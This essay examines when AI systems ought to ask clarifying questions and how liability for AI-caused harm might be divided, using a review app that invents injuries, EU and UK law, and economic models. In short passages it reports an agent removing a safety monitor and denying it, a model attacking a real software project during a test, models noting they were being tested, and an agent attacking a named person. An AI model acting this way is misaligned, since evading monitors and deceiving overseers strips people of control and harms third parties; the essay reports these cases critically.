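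OpenAI also tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz argues that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. The principle about controlling and communicating side effects used to be a fixed rule, but users can now override it. He regrets that change, although it may make little practical difference. He seems right to regret it, since side effects often affect people other than the user. In the story about the slow restaurant website, the restaurant's owner had no right to excuse the AI from taking care with the neighbouring shop's orders.

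Another change makes it harder to tell when asking the user a question would help. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), listed misunderstanding a task separately from carrying it out badly. A model that deletes every file after a user says "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, while one that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has understood it but made a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, who would have kept the two separate, the new version puts both under failures that originate with the model. Asking the user can prevent the first kind of failure but usually not the second, because the user doesn't know the right dose either.

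He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bill-paying agent is arguably one of them, since few people would pay a large invoice into a new account without checking. The name-only review is harder because no single detail looks suspicious.

### Five ways to answer two words

An app that writes reviews and receives only a blender's name and the word "review" could ask, "What happened when you used it, and would you recommend it?" The user can supply the missing facts in a line. The app shouldn't also ask about tone, length and layout, which the user can fix in seconds.

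Under the safest reasonable reading, the review app would write only what the product page supports, such as the blender's capacity and price. The result would be dull and barely a review. Askell and colleagues consider it a fault if Claude gives a watered-down answer without telling the user why. They also suggest that a system can sometimes satisfy two readings at once. If a business has told Claude to use formal English and a customer writes in French, Claude might reply formally in both languages. The review app could similarly offer a favourable outline and a critical one.

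**Acting reversibly** would mean leaving a gap marked "describe what happened when you used it", so the review looks unfinished if someone posts it. An agent with access to the shopping site could save the review as a draft. Deleting a published review doesn't fully undo its effect, because some shoppers will already have read it.

**Stating an assumption** works when the app has guessed the user's opinion, because a note such as "I've assumed you liked it" lets the user correct the guess. It doesn't work when the app has invented an event. "I've assumed the lid cut your hand" is candid, but it gives the user no better reason to make the claim. A note also doesn't help if nobody reads it before the review goes online.

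Declining would make sense if the same account had already requested thousands of reviews of moving companies. It would be excessive for a single two-word request, and Askell and colleagues stress that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. The best response is probably to ask one question and put the draft with gaps underneath for users who don't want to answer.

### When is a question worth asking?

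A simple rule compares the cost of asking with the harm that asking would prevent. The system should ask if

p × h × r > c

where p is the chance that a guess leads to harm, h is the size of that harm, r is the chance that asking would prevent it, and c is the cost of asking.

Take the app that invents an injury 60% of the time. Suppose one in twenty of those injuries ends up online, so p is 3%, and each one posted costs the blender's maker $500 on average. The expected harm is $15 per request. If a question would prevent 80% of that harm, asking saves $12. Answering takes the user 20 seconds, worth 20 cents at $36 an hour, so the app should ask. Now suppose the app has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong tone, and correcting it takes 30 cents' worth of the user's time. A question could save at most 9 cents, which is less than the 20 cents of time needed to answer it, so the app should guess.

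The app has options besides asking and guessing, so it should choose whichever has the lowest total of cost and remaining harm. Guessing comes to $15 and asking to $3.20. A draft with gaps comes to $4.55 if it prevents 70% of the harm and the user's annoyance is valued at 5 cents. The app should therefore ask, or leave gaps in the draft if nobody is there to answer.

By the same calculation, an agent has much more reason to be cautious when it is about to do something permanent. If deleting old orders from a server has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000, while a one-minute question costs 60 cents. Even if the owner is asleep for eight hours and the slow website loses $50 an hour, waiting costs only $400. Copying the files elsewhere first would be better still, because the agent could then fix the website without waiting.

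Answering the question takes the user's time, but the blender's maker suffers most of the harm. A company that tunes its app only to please users will therefore count the 20 cents and leave out the $15. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new Spec in which minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the people affected. This suggests that OpenAI wants its models to count both amounts.

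### Do models ask?

Models have tended to guess when an instruction is unclear. The main experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* split complete instructions into pieces and gave models one piece per turn. On average, they performed 39% worse than when they received everything at once. They often made assumptions early, offered a full solution too soon and then relied on it even as new details arrived.

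Asking the user for missing details seems to help. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from bug descriptions and gave coding agents a simulated user who knew what was missing. The models struggled to tell vague descriptions from complete ones, and by default they tended not to ask. When they did interact with the user, they performed up to 74% better than when they worked from the vague description alone. That is probably close to a best case, because the simulated user always had time to reply, whereas real people get bored and sometimes don't know what they want.

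Those models are now old. More recently, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, usage data can't show whether it asked at the right moments.

Asking a question is also useless if the system ignores what it learns. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real outside software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, as it reported that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model, when asked separately, often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but stated more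 often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

A rule about side effects can't fix this by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. For serious actions, limits on access are more dependable than a model's judgment. For example, an agent without the password to a shopping site can't post a fake review there, however it interprets the request.

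### Too many questions

An agent that asks fifty questions to get one refund is hardly worth using. Askell and colleagues list asking "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the ways Claude can be annoying. Too many questions also make the agent less safe, because people who face constant requests for approval learn to click "yes" without reading. In the formula, this lowers r for every question, including the one that mattered. If users read only one question in twenty, a question that would have saved $12 if read saves about 60 cents on average.

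Anthropic's usage data partly supports this worry. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some had switched from approving every step to watching the work and intervening.

An AI system should ask rarely, and mainly before steps that are hard to undo. Its question should describe what the action will do. "This will delete 40,000 orders, some of which may belong to another business" gives the user a reason to stop, whereas "Proceed?" mostly gives the company a record of consent to point to later. If a user forbids questions, as the person running MJ Rathbun did, the system should choose the safest reasonable reading, because being told not to ask doesn't give it permission to take the action it would have asked about.

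### Does the lower standard excuse obedience?

It is reasonable to worry that a lower standard for instructed acts revives the excuse of only following orders, given how readily the older models that Köbis and colleagues tested obeyed requests to cheat. Askell and colleagues do set limits, comparing Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. They say Claude shouldn't help anyone make defamatory claims about real people, and it shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm "even if asked to do so".

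Less extreme cases leave more room for abuse, especially when the instruction is broad. MJ Rathbun's personality file told the agent to "call things out". If the attack on Scott Shambaugh counted as instructed because of that line, vaguer instructions would excuse more harm, since almost anything can fall under them. The constitution defines instructed behavior as what someone explicitly requested, which avoids this problem if we apply the definition to the harmful feature. As far as anyone knows, nobody explicitly requested an attack on Shambaugh, and the user who typed a blender's name didn't request a cut hand, so the higher standard applies in both cases.

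## Should liability rise with the latitude the AI took?

Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked it to take. Legislators could write a similar idea into liability law, making a company more liable the more of the harmful feature its system chose. One version would require more care from the company, which would owe nothing if it had taken that care. Another would increase the company's share of the loss, however careful it had been. The table applies both versions, with invented percentages, to a blender review that falsely reports a cut hand and costs the blender's maker $90,000.

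| Request | Precautions the company must take | Company's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Say this blender cut my hand" | Refuse plainly harmful requests | 10%, or $9,000 |
| "Write the most damaging review possible" | Also flag any claim the user hasn't made | 50%, or $45,000 |
| The blender's name and "review" | Also test how often the app invents injuries, and fix it | 90%, or $81,000 |

Under either version, companies might try to escape liability by demanding detailed prompts. An app could make customers fill in twenty boxes about tone and length, but this wouldn't protect the company if courts looked only at who chose the harmful feature. If the company asked users "Did anything dangerous happen?", its liability would fall, and rightly so, because the facts would then come from the user. But if the company pre-filled the answer with "a vivid accident", the instruction would be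 the company's, even if the user clicked "accept".

Users might respond by staying vague, as the people who set the dial to "maximize profit" did in the die-roll experiments. They would gain little under a rising duty of care, because the company's greater duty wouldn't reduce the user's own duty to read the draft. The problem is worse if liability is divided into shares, which have to add up to 100%, because a larger share for the company leaves a smaller one for the user. Someone who wanted to hurt a rival blender firm could type two words and regenerate the review until an injury appeared. A court would have to treat choosing that draft as an instruction.

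Both versions also treat developers too leniently when their systems carry out openly harmful requests. When users asked Grok to undress real people, they specified the harmful feature themselves, so xAI would bear little liability. The rule therefore needs an exception for plainly harmful requests.

### The European Parliament's attempt

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, contains an early version of this idea. Paragraph 56 would first identify the people who are ultimately responsible, then divide liability among them according to "the actual level of instructions given to the robot" and how autonomous it is. A trainer's responsibility would increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training.

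The resolution's approach would fit today's systems badly. Liability would depend partly on how autonomous the robot is in general, but a highly autonomous system can still be given a task that leaves it little latitude, such as punctuating a lie the user dictated. It is also unclear who the "trainer" is when a developer trains the model, a deployer adds a hidden prompt and the system remembers a user's corrections. And the resolution defines a smart robot as having at least a minor physical form, which would exclude chatbots.

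The members of parliament hadn't settled on this approach either. In the same resolution, they asked the Commission to consider strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which would put liability on whoever could best reduce the risk. They also raised compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons".

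An expert group advising the Commission rejected that last idea as unnecessary in 2019. For risky technology in public places, it recommended strict liability for the operator with more control over the risk. That operator might be the person who decides to use the system and benefits from it, or the company that keeps updating and supporting it. The group used control to choose the liable operator and did not divide the loss according to the system's autonomy.

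In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25 for *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which called for a regulation on claims against operators. Operators of high-risk systems would have faced strict liability, as CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* explains. A victim could have claimed the full amount from any one of several liable operators, who would then have divided the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. A sliding scale works much better at that stage, because the victim doesn't have to wait while the companies argue about percentages.

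The Commission never proposed that regulation. It instead proposed a fault-based directive, which it dropped in 2025, and new product liability rules, which have no sliding scale.

### A switch instead of a scale

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* transfers responsibility for the driving when the car takes over. A car may drive itself only if the government has authorised it, and each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. That company must keep the car safe and legal, and have the money and competence to do so.

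The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge", who could take the controls but isn't using them. If the car jumps a red light, this person commits no offence. The company doesn't get a driving conviction either, but the government can fine it for breaking the rules of the scheme, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The user-in-charge is still responsible for:

- being fit and qualified to drive
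- setting off when the car is obviously in a dangerous state
- unpaid tolls, and where they leave the car parked
- the driving once the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out
- tampering with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

If the user-in-charge ignores a request to take over, the car must still deal with the situation safely. If it fails and an offence results, the user keeps their immunity. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents. An agent that asks a user to approve a hostile blog post shouldn't treat silence as permission.

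The Act's immunity concerns criminal offences. For compensation, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the car's insurer pay the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. It can pay less if the victim was careless, but when a court calculates that reduction, it treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. The victim therefore doesn't bear the car's share of the blame just because nobody can sue a car.

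A passenger who says "take me to the station" leaves the car to choose the route, the speed and every turn. Under the 2024 Act, liability depends on whether the car was driving itself, not on how detailed the instruction was. This is far easier to prove than a percentage, and the government must make it possible to tell which self-driving feature was on at any moment.

Most of the 2024 Act isn't in force yet, including the driver's immunity. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the rules on permits for self-driving passenger services took effect in May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" to market a vehicle that the government hasn't listed or authorised. This should make it harder to sell people a car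 that seems to drive itself while leaving them responsible for the driving. The 2018 Act is in force, but according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), the government had not published the list of vehicles it covers by February 2026.

The think tank interface cites the 2024 Act as a model for AI agents. It argues that responsibility should shift to developers, and others best placed to prevent harm, once an agent is so autonomous that its user has little control. This fits an agent that a company sells as a finished product better than it fits MJ Rathbun, whose user deliberately gave up control by telling it not to ask questions. The British government will also give drivers immunity only in cars that it has judged safe in particular places and conditions, and nobody has certified an agent to carry out an instruction like "sort out this blender business". A licensed shopping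 agent with a spending limit and a list of approved sellers would be a more realistic candidate for certification.

### Standards that don't depend on latitude

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards. It should presume that a system intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and hold the people and companies behind it to reasonable care, or to a stricter standard where one already applies to humans. Replacing a human with an AI should never reduce anyone's duty. For example, a firm that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same high level of care as a human adviser.

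A human defendant's liability often depends on what they actually knew or intended, partly because people who fear being sued for an honest mistake may keep quiet. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. But a company that faces negligence claims over every false sentence may stop its model from discussing politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interests don't justify a more lenient standard for AI than for human speakers.

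Ayres and Balkin would also hold users responsible. Someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, would count as having acted with actual malice. Other users would have to take reasonable care in writing the prompt and in deciding whether to publish the result. Ayres and Balkin expect that people may one day be able to rely on the best models without checking.

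Latitude still matters under their approach, because an app that turns two words into a customer's story creates more risk than one that corrects commas, and greater risk calls for greater care. A duty of care that rises with latitude may therefore add little to ordinary negligence law. Its main effect would be to make judges look at who chose the harmful feature, which is helpful but hardly requires a new statute.

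In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. An agent that tries one tactic after another to get a refund is closer to those agents than an app that completes a sentence, so autonomy could matter more under their proposal than it does for Ayres and Balkin.

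The law professor Ryan Abbott would compare the machine's conduct with that of a reasonable person. When a machine takes over a job that people used to do and is likely to do it more safely, he would hold its supplier liable only for negligence, rather than strictly liable. Once machines are clearly safer than people, he would judge both machines and people doing the same job by what a reasonable machine would have done.

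A court could apply this "reasonable AI" standard by sending the same two-word request to ten leading systems. If nine left a gap for the user's experience and one invented a cut hand, the tenth would have failed to meet the standard. The test is easy to run and doesn't require anyone to work out who contributed what. But if all ten invented injuries, the whole industry would pass, so a court should be able to find a common practice unreasonable. The standard works better for driving, where almost everyone agrees what a crash is, than for "write something about my neighbour", where there is no obvious right answer.

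Holding the company strictly liable, however much latitude the AI took, would be even simpler, but honest customers would then pay higher prices to cover the lies other customers dictated. A company that couldn't tell true complaints from false ones might also refuse to write any.

Economists disagree about whether strict liability makes new technology safer. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) compares liability rules in a model where human-driven and self-driving cars share the roads. Strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers leads to better investment in safety than negligence does, and more people buy self-driving cars. In Herbert Dawid's model, stricter liability delays the arrival of self-driving cars and weakens the incentive to make them safer in the short and medium term. Direct safety regulation works better than stricter liability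 in that model. These results may not carry over to a review app, which can go on sale within a week and cause harm that few regulators will notice.

Another option is to make the user pay because the user benefits. This is reasonable for a business that replaces its complaints department with an AI and keeps the savings. But it is harsh on someone who saved ten minutes on a review and now owes $90,000, especially when the AI company collects a fee from every customer.

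### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take precautions only when they cost less than the harm.

Suppose 100,000 people a year give a review app only the blender's name, and 3% of them post a false report of an injury that costs the maker $500. The total harm is $1.5 million a year. For $200,000 a year, the company could run a check that flags any experience the user hadn't mentioned. Or each user could spend a minute reading the draft, which would cost $60,000 in total if their time is worth $36 an hour. If each precaution would prevent 80% of the harm, the users can prevent it at lower cost than the company, even though the system chose nearly everything in the reviews.

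The answer is different for the hot-soup recipe, where asking whether the stock is hot would cost the company $30,000 a year and prevent $160,000 worth of burns. If all 100,000 cooks spent five minutes researching the recipe instead, their time would cost $300,000, more than the $200,000 that all the burns cost. The cooking app and the review app both took a lot of latitude, but only the cooking app's company is clearly the cheapest avoider, so latitude is an imperfect guide to who should pay.

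The calculation for the reviews leaves out whether liability would change anyone's behaviour. Many users don't know that the app invents injuries, and some have no money to lose. If making users liable got only one in ten to read their drafts, it would prevent $120,000 of harm, compared with $1.2 million if the company ran its check. Even with that check in place, it would still be worth having users read their drafts, which would prevent another $240,000 of harm at a cost of $60,000. Ordinary negligence can require care from both sides, whereas a rule that puts the whole loss on one side gives the other less reason to be careful.

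Companies also decide how much latitude their systems have. *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, by Chen and Hua, studies semi-autonomous products that might cause a disaster too large for the company to pay for in full. It finds that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if it reduces research. This reason for liability to rise with autonomy doesn't depend on who deserves the blame. Under such a rule, a victim or the state might collect $600 for a $500 loss.

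### Why splitting the loss can backfire

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the user or the developer should pay when someone follows an AI's false advice and harms a third party. In their model, the user can check the advice. The developer can spend money to make it more accurate, but the user can't see how much.

Imagine a kitchen shop that can earn $4,000 by selling a batch of blenders for use with hot soup. There is a 30% chance that the blenders are unsafe, in which case customers suffer burns worth $20,000 and the shop's reputation suffers another $4,000 of damage. The shop asks an AI, which has sound information 60% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Checking the answer costs $200 and exposes 80% of the guesses, and the shop drops the sale if it finds one. (The shop and the 60% are invented, but the other figures match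 a graph in the paper, read as thousands of dollars.)

When the AI answers "safe", there is still about a 10% chance that the blenders are dangerous. The shop's average profit then depends on how much of the customers' losses it would have to pay:

| Shop's share of customers' losses | Sells without checking | Checks first |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1,677 | $2,303 |
| Half | $2,645 | $2,497 |
| None | $3,613 | $2,690 |

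The shop checks the AI's answers when it is fully liable, but not when it pays half or nothing. However, the more the shop pays, the less reason the developer has to improve the AI. If the shop pays for everything, the developer has no reason to improve it, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. The developer raises the share of answers based on sound information from 60% to about 66% if it pays half, and to about 72% if it pays for everything.

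The average gain per question, after harm and costs, is about $1,430 if the shop is liable, $1,380 if the developer is, and $1,250 if they split the loss equally. The equal split does worst because the shop stops checking and the developer makes only half the improvement. The shop would start checking again if its share were about 60%, but a court that set shares by latitude would reach that figure only by luck. This is a more serious problem for the proposal to raise the company's share with latitude than the difficulty of measuring latitude.

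The best rule also changes as AI improves. With these figures, it is better to make the shop liable until the AI has sound information about 65% of the time. Above that, it is better to make the developer liable, because checking becomes less valuable. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable can be better only if it gets the user to check. But if users could see how accurate a system was, making them liable would also give the developer the right incentive, because the developer could charge more for a better product. This is a good reason to publish independent tests of how often a system makes things up.

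The model assumes that both sides can pay, but many individual users can't. It doesn't cover latitude, because the AI only recommends whether to go ahead. It also leaves out the possibility that a user could make the advice worse by omitting a crucial fact, such as that the stock is boiling.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer is liable if the user checked, and the user is liable otherwise. This encourages checking, but sometimes too much, because people may check only to protect themselves. It also requires proof that the user checked, and sometimes proof of what they found.

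The cost of proof is a problem for every rule that depends on what each side did. Rerunning a prompt several hundred times and hiring an expert to explain the results might cost $10,000, which isn't worth spending over a false review that cost a firm $500. The proposal to treat inseparable contributions as equivalent would avoid some of this expense, but only where tracing them is impractical. For common apps, a regulator could run the tests once and publish how often each app invents harmful details, so that every victim could use the results. Courts could also presume that the system chose the harmful feature unless the company produced a log showing otherwise. Proving that a user checked the draft would remain difficult, because a log can show how long it was open but not whether anybody read it.
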